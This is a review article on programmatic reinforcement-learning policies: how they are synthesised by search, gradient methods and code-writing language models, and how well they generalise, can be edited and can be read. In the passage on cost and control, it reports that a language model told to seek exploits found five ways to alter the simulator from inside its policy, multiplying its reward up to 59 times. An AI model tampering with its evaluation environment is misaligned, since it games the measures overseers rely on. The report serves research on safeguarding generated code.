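NDPS crashed exactly as often as the networks it copied. PROPEL crashed much less often, but it started from the hand-written controller in the first column. When Verma and colleagues started it from a trained neural network instead, the resulting programs failed on several tracks. PROPEL's low crash rates are therefore partly due to the hand-written controller, which was simple, slow and safe.

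### State machines and maps of programs

The racing program computes each action from only the last few readings. Some tasks have stages, and the right action depends on which stage the agent has reached. In 2020, Inala, Bastani and colleagues developed a way to learn policies for such tasks as state machines. Rajabpour and colleagues illustrate this with a car leaving a tight parking space. In one mode the car drives forward and to the left. When it comes within 0.30 of the car in front, the policy switches to a second mode and the car reverses to the right. The two modes alternate until there is room to pull out, and another mode straightens the car.

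This method also uses a teacher, in this case an optimiser that looks for plain sequences of actions that earn a high reward without straying far from what the current state machine would do. The learner then groups similar stretches of these sequences into modes and searches for the conditions that trigger each switch, such as "distance in front is at most 0.30". The output is a compact state machine that keeps track of its current mode. The method's weakness is that the number of possible switches between different modes grows quickly, from 12 with 4 modes to 90 with 10.

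In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) raise this objection to state machines and add that the racing method needs a new template for every task. Their system, LEAPS, uses neither templates nor teachers. It needs only the programming language, a simulator and a reward to write programs with loops and conditions for Karel, the simulated grid robot.

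LEAPS first trains two neural networks, one that turns a program into a list of numbers and another that turns the numbers back into a program. Trivedi and colleagues generated 50,000 random Karel programs, averaging about 18 symbols and no longer than 44, and used most of them for this training. Training also pushes programs that behave alike towards similar lists of numbers. For instance, "Repeat twice: move" and "move, move" look different but should have similar lists.

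To solve a task, LEAPS picks a batch of points on the map, decodes each into a program, runs the programs and picks the next batch closer to the points whose programs scored best. Small steps on the map tend to produce small changes in behaviour, which makes searching the map easier than searching by editing symbols. The same map can be used for new tasks without retraining.

The search can still be long. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026) reports that it examined between 295 and 30,278 different programs per task. The paper's alternative, a transformer trained on the same 50,000 programs, examined between 28 and 63 and found programs that scored at least as well on five of six tasks. LEAPS also depends on its map. On the original small grids, it earned the full reward for climbing stairs and crossing a maze but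 averaged 0.45 on two other tasks, according to scores that Rajabpour and colleagues reproduce. A solution much longer than 44 symbols would be outside its training data.

### Training a softened program

These searches score a program mainly by its total reward or how closely it matches a teacher, and discard most of what happened in each test run. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, uses more of that experience, but it works by adjusting quantities a little at a time. An ordinary program has few quantities that can be adjusted this way, because it either contains a given if-statement or it doesn't. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Without Oracles* (Qiu and Zhu, 2022) addressed this with π-PRL, which trains a blend of many programs at once and needs no teacher.

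The language allows a program to be either an action or an if-statement that ends in further actions and if-statements. π-PRL softens it in two ways. Wherever the program could stop or continue with another condition, the blend gives each option a probability. The conditions themselves also become gradual. Each compares a weighted sum of sensor values, φ(*s*), with zero, and the "if" branch receives a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−φ(*s*))). At φ = 0 the two branches count equally, and at φ = 2 the "if" branch gets 88% of the weight. The policy adds up the contributions of every path ζ through this tree of possible programs:

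$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_{\zeta}P(\zeta)\,\pi_{\zeta}(a\mid s)$$

Gradient descent can adjust all of these probabilities and weights together. To produce a normal program, the algorithm then keeps the most probable structure, turns the gradual conditions into ordinary ones, and trains the constants a little more.

This conversion can ruin the policy, because training improved the blend and not the single program that remains. *DiPRL* gives the change in expected return as:

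$$J(\tilde\pi)-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[m\,\bigl(Q_{\text{keep}}(s)-Q_{\text{del}}(s)\bigr)\right]$$

Here *m* is the share of probability on the deleted paths, and the two *Q* terms are the average values of the kept and deleted paths. Suppose the conversion deletes paths with 40% of the probability, and their average value is 2 points higher than that of the kept paths in every state. With γ = 0.9, the converted program loses 10 × 0.4 × 2 = 8 points. If the deleted paths had only 1% of the probability, the loss would be 0.2 points.

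DiPRL's remedy is to make the blend settle on one structure during training. It measures the remaining uncertainty by the entropy of the paths:

$$H=-\sum_{\zeta}P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta)$$

Two equally likely paths give an entropy of 0.69. If one has a probability of 99%, the entropy is 0.06. DiPRL penalises entropy above a small target and adjusts the penalty's strength during training. If the penalty is too weak, useful behaviour stays spread over several paths, but too strong a penalty commits the learner to a poor program before it has tried the alternatives. The paper proves that *m* can never exceed *H*, so low entropy limits the damage from deleting paths. The proof assumes the conditions stay gradual, so it does not cover any loss from making them sharp.

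The effect is clear in the following tasks, which involve fetching a key to open a door, running over hurdles, walking through a maze on four legs and pushing an object. Each figure is the average reward over three runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Blend | Just after conversion | After more training | DiPRL | Neural network (PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
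| HalfCheetah Hurdle | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 | −780 |
| Ant CrossMaze | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 | −657 |
| Pusher2D | −82 | −103 | −80 | −79 | −87 |

On the hurdles and in the maze, further training recovered less than half of the performance lost in conversion. In the maze, DiPRL also scored below the original blend, so committing to one program still reduced performance there. Three runs per method is a small sample, and some results varied enormously, with a standard deviation of 916 for the −444 result.

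The resulting programs can be very short. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, DiPRL reached the maximum score with a single rule, which pushes the cart left if

$$0.16+0.31x+2.1v+6.6\theta+2.3\omega<0$$

and right otherwise. The variables are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and rate of turn. Anyone can work out the action with a calculator, although the rule gives no reason for a weight of 6.6. In the other experiments, programs could contain up to six levels of conditions, each of them a weighted sum like this one. The language has no loops, and attempts to enrich it may cost readability. Wu, Shen and colleagues, for example, built recurrent neural networks into programs of this type.

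### Language models that write code

A language model starts with general knowledge of programming, physics and robots that the other automatic methods lack. Liang, Huang and colleagues first used this knowledge to control robots in Code as Policies (2022). According to Gallego's summary in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), the model saw a few examples and then wrote code that processed the output of the robot's perception software and set the parameters of ready-made control routines. The model was not trained for the individual task. Later systems run the code, report the outcome to the model and prompt it for a better version.

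Language models are better at choosing the form of a controller than at choosing its constants. A program may have the right structure but fail because one number is 3 when it should be 9. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues, October 2025) therefore uses a language model to choose the structure and an optimiser to tune the numbers. The model, which is small at 7 billion parameters, writes a program after seeing two of the best earlier ones. Software replaces every number in the program with a placeholder, and the optimiser spends 100 rounds changing the values at random and keeping changes that raise the reward. The best programs then go into later prompts.

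With the same computing time, the optimiser raised the reward on all five test tasks. The reward rose from 533 to 591 for swinging up a pendulum and from 34 to 153 for a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. The searches took 2 to 10 hours on two consumer graphics cards, and every final program had fewer than 35 lines.

Short code can still mislead its readers. The program for catching a ball in a cup makes its horizontal movement depend on this test:

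```
abs(ball_pos[0] - cup_pos[0]) > -12.071
```

An absolute value is never negative, so the test is always true, and the program's other condition has the same defect. The variable `ball_pos` holds three numbers, although the ball moves in a plane and has only two coordinates. In the program for another four-legged robot, one branch sets twelve joint commands but can never run, because the program takes the first branch whose condition is met, and every state that meets this branch's condition also meets the one before it. The optimiser rewards only performance, so it gives no reward for removing such leftovers.

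By September 2026, coding agents could handle much harder problems. These are language models that can also run commands, write their own tests and revise their work. Merler and colleagues gave the agents a description of each task-and-motion-planning environment, access to a simulator and a budget of $20 per attempt. They then froze each finished program and tested it on 100 new problems without using a language model.

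On the 16 environments that had hand-engineered planners, programs written by OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra solved 95% of problems, while the planners solved 47%. Programs written by Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 5 solved 82%, and those written by Codex with the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 56%. The programs were also quicker. Where the number of objects varied, Astra's programs needed half a second of computing per problem, compared with 29 seconds for the planners.

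The freedom to experiment seems to account for much of this success. Averaged over all 28 environments, the first draft by Opus 5 solved about 7% of problems. A fixed loop that returned error messages and failed cases raised this to 28%. The same model reached 74% as a coding agent that chose its own tests, even without the simulator's source code, which the other two methods had. The agent also had extended reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of testing. In one case, the agent needed to know the exact geometry of a robot arm. It moved the arm while the arm held a cube, compared the cube's positions with its predictions, and reduced the average error from 39 to 2 millimetres.

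Many failures came from a wrong idea of the goal. In a block-sorting task, Astra's programs assigned cubes to bins according to their order in the data, a rule that worked with four cubes and failed every time with twenty. When Astra had access to the source code, which contained the real rule, success rose from 43% to 95%. On a shelf-stacking task, success rates ranged from 0% to 100% across Opus 5's attempts, and the worst program never identified the right shelf. Tasks that involved sweeping or pouring many small objects remained largely unsolved.

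*HuGo* (Choi, Ye and colleagues, 2026), also from September 2026, applies code generation to humanoid robots. A language model responds too slowly to keep a robot upright, so it writes code that can run fast enough to do so. At each step, the program outputs ten numbers: three for walking and heading, three for the position of each hand, and one for body height. An existing neural network translates these into joint movements. The language model receives no examples and no library of skills. After each round of tests, it uses measurements and video frames from one attempt, usually a failed one, to propose a small edit to the program. The system keeps the edit only if the success rate rises.

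In simulation, the programs passed through low gates in 100% of trials and narrow gates in 96%, pushed a box to a target in 89%, pressed a button in 80% and lifted a box in 76%. These figures are for the best of ten independent attempts. Across all tasks and two movement networks, the average success rate was 44% for a single attempt and 79% for the best of ten. An agent trained by reinforcement learning on the same commands succeeded in at most 11% of trials on any task.

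Errors typically involved contact: programs moved the robot's hands straight to the width of the box without first leaving clearance, which knocked the box off its stand when the less precise movement network was used. The language model identified the fall but did not trace it to the path of the arms, so its edits never addressed the cause. A short human-written hint about the geometry raised success from 25% to 72%. Success in simulation also did not reliably predict success on the real robot. Of two button-pressing programs that each succeeded in 90% of simulated trials, one succeeded in 93% of real trials and the other in 20%.

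### Cost and control

No study has run all these methods on the same task, so their costs are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Cost | Simulator | Program length | What the program can express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-writing | Expert time for every task | Optional | No fixed limit | Whatever the author allows |
| Search | Training a network or a map, then hours of search | Needed | Up to five nested conditions in NDPS, 44 symbols in the LEAPS training data | Only what the grammar allows |
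| Softened program | One training run per task | Needed | Up to six levels of conditions | If-else rules only |
| Language model | About $11 per humanoid task, up to $20 per planning program | Needed for testing, unless a real robot is available | Under 35 lines for small controllers, no set limit for coding agents | Usually anything in Python |

The $11 covers the language model fees for ten attempts but not the cost of training the movement network. Even so, the process took a few hours, while the reinforcement-learning agent needed more than two days of training and a hand-designed reward for each task. For a new task with a good simulator, a language model is probably now the cheapest way to get a working program.

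Having a language model write Python also gives the designer the least control over what the program contains. Python lacks the limits of a restricted grammar, so developers add external checks. Gallego's system, for example, rejects code that tries to open files or use the network, then runs it for 50 steps to catch crashes. He found no cheating in his ordinary experiments, but when he instructed a model to look for exploits, it found five ways to alter the simulator from inside the policy, and these raised the reward by up to 59 times. No program in Karel's language could do this, because the language has no expression that refers to the simulator. A designer can get some of the same protection by having the language model write in a small language and rejecting anything outside its grammar, but this rules out solutions that the grammar's author did not foresee.

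## Expert knowledge and performance in unfamiliar conditions

An expert can build knowledge into a programmatic agent in at least six places, including the grammar. The table lists them with examples for a network defender. Some of the examples are invented.

| Place | What the expert decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primitives | What the agent can do | Observe, Defend, Validate and Alert |
| Grammar | What a program can express | Defend may combine rate limits and blacklists, but nothing else |
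| Sensors | What a program may read | Traffic volume, but not the contents of packets |
| Preconditions | When a program may run | Restore only a machine that a detector has flagged |
| Constants | Where the thresholds lie | A rate limit of 500 |
| Default action | What the agent does when nothing else applies | Alert |

A neural network can also use most of this knowledge. It can choose from the expert's library, have its actions masked according to the preconditions, receive only the selected sensors and fall back on the same default action. Only the grammar and the readable constants require a program. A common claim is that programs perform better out-of-distribution, that is, in conditions unlike those of the agent's training or design. If this is because experts picked good sensors for them, a network with the same sensors should do about as well.

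### Changing behaviour by editing a line

Programs have a clearer advantage when an expert has found a fault and wants to correct it. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks on Atari games and converted them into short Python programs made of if-statements. The manual for *Seaquest*, the submarine game, tells players to rescue divers, but the agents earned their reward by killing enemies. Neither the network nor the program brought the divers it had collected to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one rule at the top of the program:

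```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
```

The agent had rescued at least one diver in 18.6% of cases. With the new rule, it did so in 98.5%.

In *Pong*, one of the program's six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the height of the ball, a fault inherited from its neural teacher. The two heights are 99.9% correlated because the paddle follows the ball so closely. Kohler and colleagues replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y`. The program then played the normal game as well as before, and it no longer got worse when the opponent stood still after returning the ball. Other researchers had removed the same fault from a neural network, but they had to retrain it with the opponent hidden.

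An edit to a program can be as small as changing one number. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent wrote a program for a simulated two-legged robot, which kept falling because its body moved ahead of its supporting foot. The agent lowered a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22 in two rules, which let the robot switch legs earlier. In the illustrated run, the robot then stayed upright until the time limit.

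Programs are easy to edit but harder to improve. In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), a language model revised programs that played Atari games after every episode. One *Pong* revision aimed the paddle at the ball's predicted position five steps ahead and cut the tolerance from 8 pixels to 4, which raised the score from −8 to +18. Across all 360 episodes, however, 72% of scores were below the run's previous best, and 28% were more than a quarter lower than the preceding score. Developers therefore need to test each edit and keep the old version.

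### What an edit costs

The effort needed to edit a program also depends on how the program is organised. In *On the programming effort required to generate Behavior Trees*, Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2022) compared behaviour trees with finite state machines, in which each state runs one routine and explicit transitions lead to other states. Both controlled a simulated robot that fetched and delivered a cube. They measured effort by counting the nodes and connections that an engineer would have to add, remove or replace.

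On this small task, making the robot recharge whenever its battery ran low took 8 edits in both the tree and the state machine. When the task grew to finding and delivering five cubes, the same addition took 6 edits in the tree and 26 in the state machine. The engineer adds one branch at the left of the tree, where every tick reaches it before the rest of the task. The state machine needs a battery check and a transition to the recharging state in every state, because the battery may run low in any of them.

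A follow-up by Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, covered more additions to the small task, and the state machine was sometimes cheaper:

| Addition | Edits to behaviour tree | Edits to state machine |
|---|---|---|
| Tuck in the arm after grasping | 6 | 5 |
| Try a safer route if the first one fails | 2 | 4 |
| Dock at the end | 8 | 5 |
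| Recharge when the battery is low | 8 | 8 |
| Recharge, in the five-cube task | 6 | 26 |

These figures measure changes to a diagram, not an engineer's hours or mistakes. In 2022, Iovino and colleagues also described state machines as more intuitive to build at first. The robot behaved much the same under both, so the benefit of behavior trees is that large programs are easier to maintain, not that the robot performs better.

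### New race tracks

The usual evidence that programs generalise better comes from the racing, Karel and parking experiments described earlier. In June 2025, Rajabpour and colleagues re-examined all three. They suspected that the racing programs had coped with new tracks because they drove slowly, so they trained neural drivers with a reward that made speed less attractive:

$$\beta V\cos\theta-|V\sin\theta|-V|d|$$

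Here *V* is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and *d* is the distance from the centre line on the simulator's scale. The original reward has β = 1, and the cautious one has β = 0.5. For a car on the centre line, going faster raises the original reward only if the car points within 45° of the track's direction, and the cautious reward only if it points within about 27°. For a car that points straight along the track, going faster raises either reward only while *d* is below β.

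The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds. The networks and programs trained on either G-Track-1 or Aalborg, and the tracks listed below each training track were new to them. Each percentage is the share of cautious networks that finished the new track, counting only those that had learned their training track.

| Track | Program (NDPS) | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
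|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed after 1,608 m | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed after 1,902 m | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed after 1,688 m | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed after 3,232 m | 2:46 (100%) |

With the original reward, the networks crashed on every new track. The cautious reward slowed them down, and most of those that learned their training track could finish the others. The networks trained on Aalborg with this reward were faster than the programs on all three tracks.

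However, training with the cautious reward was unreliable. Only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete G-Track-1, and only 4 of 15 learned to complete Aalborg. Engineers would discard the failed networks before use. A more serious problem is that about a quarter of the 13 networks that completed G-Track-1 failed on G-Track-2, and almost a third failed on E-Road.

Speed may not explain the whole difference. The cautious networks were slower than the programs on G-Track-1, yet some failed on new tracks that all three programs finished. But three programs are too few to show that programs are more reliable. If each program had the same chance of finishing G-Track-2 as the cautious networks, all three would finish about 45% of the time.

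### Larger grids

In Trivedi and colleagues' experiments with Karel, the grid robot, the programs and the comparison networks received different information. The programs had access only to the few local facts that Karel's language can test. One network received the whole grid. Another received local facts and had a recurrent memory, which is harder to train.

Rajabpour and colleagues tried a simpler network that received the local facts and its own last action, which serves as a very small memory. On a staircase, for example, Karel's surroundings can look the same going up as going down, and the last action helps the network tell the two apart.

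All agents trained on 8×8 or 12×12 grids. Each entry below gives the average score on those grids, then the score on a 100×100 grid. A score of 1 is the full reward.

| Task | Program (LEAPS) | Network, whole grid | Recurrent network, local facts | Simple network, local facts and last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
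| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

The simple network kept its perfect score in four of the five tasks, probably because local facts look the same on a grid of any size. A strategy such as following the wall on the right still works when the maze grows. A network that receives the whole grid can learn to depend on details of the small grids. In Harvester, every method failed on the large grid.

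The simple network also beat the programs in TopOff and FourCorner. Rajabpour and colleagues searched for good training settings for their network but took the programs' scores from the original paper, so the comparison does not show that networks are better. It does show that generalising in these four tasks did not require a program, because a simple network did at least as well with the restricted inputs that an expert had chosen when designing the language.

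### Tighter parking spaces

The parking results are more favourable to programs. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines with the method of Inala and colleagues, as well as 15 neural networks, and tried each from 100 starting positions. The two parked cars were 12.0 to 13.5 units apart in training and 11.0 to 12.0 units apart in the test.

| Result | Programs | Networks |
|---|---|---|
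| Success rate, training distances | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Success rate, tighter distances | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Solved all 100 starts, training distances | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Solved all 100 starts, tighter distances | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

The programs' success rate fell by 0.10 and the networks' by 0.68, but the networks started much higher, and in the tighter spaces the two rates were about equal. The bottom two rows matter more for safety. Six networks had a perfect record in training but none did in the test, so the training record was misleading. Two programs had a perfect record in both. Developers could discard the other 28 programs, although two successes are weak evidence that programs have a general advantage.

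### Tasks that need memory

Rajabpour and colleagues argue that programs should do best in tasks that need data structures which networks struggle to learn, such as stacks, which return the newest item first, and queues, which return the oldest first. They designed a maze with wide corridors and few walls, where wall-following is no longer enough. A language model wrote and revised programs for this maze and arrived at breadth-first search after 21 rounds.

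Breadth-first search keeps a queue of cells to explore. It takes the cell at the front, adds that cell's unvisited neighbours to the back, and repeats this until it reaches the goal. It explores every cell one step from the start before any cell two steps away, so the first path it finds is a shortest one. The queue can grow with the maze. The program scored 1.00 on both the 20×20 training mazes and 100×100 mazes, while a recurrent network scored 0.09 and 0.11 respectively.

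The program and the network did not have the same information, although equal inputs were central to the Karel comparison. The language model's prompt included instructions for reading the positions of every wall and the goal, so the program could plan the whole route before Karel moved. The network had only local observations. It also failed on the training mazes, so its score reflects a failure to learn rather than to generalise. The program's score comes from a single run of the search.

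The experiments by Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence about memory, because their programs and networks received the same observations while running. In a task that requires remembering a cue, the programs succeeded every time, while DQN, a standard neural method, succeeded 22% of the time. DreamerV3, which learns a neural model of its environment, did not reach 80% in any of three runs. The programs did just as well when the coding agent wrote them without access to the environment's source code. However, the coding agent started with a language model's general knowledge, while the networks learned from scratch. Remembering a cue is also much simpler than managing a queue.

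### Programs in changed environments

A broader test suggests that symbolic agents lose less performance than neural ones when a game changes. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on about 30 variations of 17 Atari games. Most variations were simplifications, such as a road-crossing game in which the cars have stopped. Every type of agent did worse overall than in the original games. SCoBots, symbolic agents that work from lists of objects, had the smallest loss, about 20%. People adapted far better in a study with 128 participants. SCoBots differ from most of the neural agents in both inputs and form, so this result also can't show which difference explains their smaller loss. One neural agent, IMPALA, still scored above expert human level on average after the changes.

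Some programs keep working without edits when the physics change. Ahmed and colleagues took three programs for *Flappy Bird*, in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes, and changed the game in eight ways. All three kept the bird flying until the time limit under stronger gravity, added drag, a mid-game increase in gravity and narrower gaps. In five cases where a program failed, software refitted its constants without changing its structure. After refitting, the program lasted until the time limit in three cases and improved in the other two. Refitting could not fix the programs when gravity was reversed, because the game then required different rules. Ahmed and colleagues report no neural network results for these changes, so the experiment does not show that a network would have done worse.

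Other programs fail after changes that look minor. Zhang and colleagues tested a program that had a 100% success rate at avoiding moving obstacles on an 8×8 grid. Its success rate fell to 84% on a 16×16 grid, and to 15% and 19% on smaller grids with random layouts. In four grid tasks, changing the field of view from 7×7 cells to 5×5 cells or the whole grid cut success from 100% to between 0% and 11%, because the programs depended on the old observation format.

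The coding agent could often repair these programs quickly. After one revision, without trial runs, success rates returned to 100% on all three new obstacle grids and to at least 98% in the tasks with a new field of view. Repairs to programs for the combat game *StarCraft* were less dependable. A program written for eight units against nine could not run with other numbers of units. Revised versions won 94% of battles with 10 against 11, 14% with 5 against 6, and none with 27 against 30. When Zhang and colleagues shortened the units' sight range in the original battle, the program's win rate fell from 85% to 4%, and after revision it fell to 2%. Networks trained with the shorter range won 95%.

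The programs' main advantage in these tests was therefore that they could be repaired quickly. But the coding agent had a description of the new task and the source code of the new environment. A network defender facing a new kind of attack would have neither, and someone would first have to notice that conditions had changed.

### When the built-in knowledge is wrong or incomplete

Built-in knowledge is especially valuable when an agent cannot experiment. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a simulated kitchen robot, where the coding agent had to work from recorded data containing few complete demonstrations. When it could also read the environment's source code, it wrote programs that finished all four jobs in 92% of episodes, compared with 3% without the code. In 16 tasks where the coding agent could run its own tests, access to the code raised the average score in eight, lowered it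 in three and made no difference in five. However, mistakes in built-in knowledge are also harder to discover when the agent cannot experiment.

A mistake can be as small as two conditions in the wrong order. Iovino and colleagues describe a behaviour tree in which a robot may put down a cube only if it is at the delivery point and holding the cube. If the tree checks the location first, the robot drives to the delivery point, finds that it has no cube and sets off to fetch one. As soon as it moves, the location check fails and sends it back. The robot repeats this indefinitely, even though both conditions are correct. Checking for the cube first prevents the loop.

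Correct knowledge can also go out of date. Suppose an engineer sets a rate limit of 500 packets per second when no customer sends more than 200. If a new video service raises normal traffic to 700, the limit will slow down legitimate customers. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a program for a grid of four rooms relied on the rule that each inner wall has exactly one opening. This let it infer walls it had not yet observed and reach the goal in 28 steps on average, compared with 34 for programs written without the source code. If someone added a second opening, the program could treat it as wall.

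An expert who leaves out information limits what the agent can learn. Kohler and colleagues point out that a *Seaquest* agent cannot learn to respond to its oxygen level if the list of symbols omits it. Similarly, software that treats the walls in *Ms. Pac-Man* as background removes information that the agent needs to get through the maze. Leaving out inputs helped the simple network on Karel's larger grids, but only because the remaining inputs were enough for the task.

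## Whether people can understand the programs

One way to define interpretability is by what a person can predict. A policy is simulatable if someone who has the program and a state can work out what the agent will do. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), Zachary Lipton distinguished between following one decision and reading the whole model. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues apply this distinction to policies in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025). Following one decision means reproducing the calculation that leads from a state to an action, while reading the whole policy means going through everything it might do in any state.

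A single decision in a deep decision tree can be easy to trace even when the whole tree is hard to understand. A tree with 1,024 leaves contains 1,023 tests. If the tree is balanced, each decision uses only ten of them, so an engineer with a printout could find the action in a minute or two. To know everything the tree might do, the engineer would have to study all 1,023 tests. A small neural network can be short but hard to trace. With two inputs, four hidden units and three outputs, it has only 27 weights and constants, which fit on a few lines, but working out a single action can involve all of them.

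How much of a program an engineer has to understand depends on the job. Finding out why a customer lost their connection at 3:14 requires following one decision, while approving a network defender before it goes into service requires reading the whole policy.

### One decision worked out by hand

Kohler and colleagues print a complete policy for mountain car, a standard test problem. A car sits in a valley, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill on the right, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. The policy computes a score for each action from the car's position *p* and velocity *v*, then takes the action with the highest score:

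```
Push left:   0.969*p - 30.830*v + 0.575
No push:    -0.205*p + 22.592*v - 0.630
Push right: -0.763*p +  8.237*v + 0.054
```

Suppose the car is near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, and moving right at 0.02. The score for pushing right is −0.763 × (−0.5) + 8.237 × 0.02 + 0.054 = 0.600. The table gives all three scores for this state and for a car moving left at the same speed.

| Velocity | Push left | No push | Push right | Action |
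|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.02 | −0.526 | −0.076 | 0.600 | Push right |
| −0.02 | 0.707 | −0.979 | 0.271 | Push left |

In both cases the policy pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, so the car climbs higher with each swing. Each decision takes six multiplications, so it is easy to follow. But the strategy does not appear in the formulas, and a reader who knew nothing about the valley would have trouble guessing it from the numbers.

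Two examples also do not establish a rule. Subtracting the score for pushing left from the score for pushing right gives

$$-1.732\,p+39.067\,v-0.521$$

At position −0.5 this is positive whenever *v* is above about −0.009. A car drifting left more slowly than that therefore gets a push to the right, against its motion. At the same position, a car moving right faster than about 0.067 gets no push. "Push in the direction of motion" is a useful summary of this policy but wrong in some states, and a reader finds them only by analysing the formulas as a whole.

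### Measuring readability without readers

Studies with human readers are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for measurements that a computer could make instead. They trained about 40,000 simple policies to imitate neural networks on control problems, simulated robots and Atari games. The policies were of four kinds: weighted sums like the one above, decision trees, trees that test combinations of inputs, and small neural networks. They measured how long a computer took to choose an action, as a stand-in for the effort of following one decision, and the size of the program in bytes, as a stand-in for the effort of reading the whole policy.

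These measurements mean little unless all the policies are in the same form. A single line such as `policy.predict(s)` can call a large neural network, and specialised software can run that line very fast. Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrote the policies as plain Python, with every arithmetic step written out, and ran them on the same type of processor. Before this rewriting, policies of the same kind had almost the same running time and size even when their parameter counts differed greatly.

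After the rewriting, the two measures gave different results about which kind of policy was easier to understand. Decision trees chose actions faster than neural networks, but some networks were smaller than trees with a similar number of parameters.

No kind of policy offered the best trade-off between performance and interpretability on every task. A small neural network did best on a spacecraft-landing task, while a tree did best on *Pong*. No policy solved *Seaquest*, where 180 numbers describe the state. The number of values in the state was the best predictor of how long a good policy took to run. Having an expert select a short list of inputs may therefore improve readability more than choosing between a tree and a network.

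However, a computer's effort differs from a person's. Multiplying 30.830 by 0.02 takes a processor about as long as comparing two numbers, but it takes most people much longer. The measurements also don't capture meaning. Replacing the name `ball_y` with `s[7]` makes a program smaller but no easier to understand. Kohler and colleagues support their measures by showing that the results lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, but nobody read the 40,000 policies. The method also cannot yet handle loops whose length depends on the state, because the written-out program would change size from one step to the next. Many programs for Karel, the grid robot, contain such loops.

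In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2024), Bashir, Bowling and Lelis proposed using language models as readers to score how interpretable a program is. One model explains the program in words, and another tries to rebuild it from the explanation alone. The score is high if the rebuilt program behaves like the original. In their tests, deliberately obscured versions of programs scored lower than the originals.

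This score depends on whether an explanation preserves the program's behavior, which running time and file size cannot measure. But a language model can keep track of hundreds of conditions without fatigue, so an engineer may still be unable to understand a program that the model explains well. Kohler and colleagues also object that querying language models is too inefficient for experiments as large as theirs.

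### Tests with people

The older user studies that Kohler and colleagues rely on mostly concern classifiers, which sort cases into categories. In three studies from 2010 and 2011, people found decision trees easier to understand than models based on equations. Those participants did not have to predict the behavior of an agent whose every action changes the next situation.

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) tested a policy for such an agent with 50 people. They had trained a neural network to play the video game *Ms. Pac-Man* and converted it into a decision tree. Participants received the tree and four game states, and worked out the tree's action in each. The researchers timed each answer, and participants then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

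The test had no comparison group in which people tried to predict what a set of equations, a longer tree or the original network would do, so the results cannot show that a tree is easier to understand than these alternatives. Qian and colleagues chart the answers and ratings but give no accuracy rate in the text. They conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust.

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026), which first appeared in October 2025, probably describes the same study as *ReShap*. It describes the same game, tasks and measures in almost the same words, but with 30 participants, all trained in reinforcement learning. The questions printed in *ReShap* also match the tree in the earlier paper. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, which that tree tests, while the tree printed in *ReShap*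 starts with feature 13. The later study may therefore be an enlarged version of the earlier one, and the two should not count as independent evidence.

One of the four questions shows how little a correct answer may require. It gives the following values, which lead to an action in three steps of the earlier tree:

| Test in the tree | Value in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is feature 12 at most 14,173.3? | 6,892.5 | Yes |
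| Is feature 4 at most 2,304.7? | 765.0 | Yes |
| Is feature 2 at most 6,694.6? | 6,187.5 | Yes: choose action 7 |

Participants only need to compare numbers to answer correctly. The numbers are values of features that a neural network computed from the screen, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that these features have no explicit meaning, so a participant could get all four questions right without knowing whether Ms. Pac-Man was chasing a pellet or fleeing a ghost.

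The same method produced a much clearer tree for the spacecraft-landing task, where the inputs are physical quantities. One path fires the main engine if the craft is falling fast enough and not rotating too fast in one direction. A reader can see what this rule does and why. The human study did not include this tree, so it could not measure how much meaningful inputs help.

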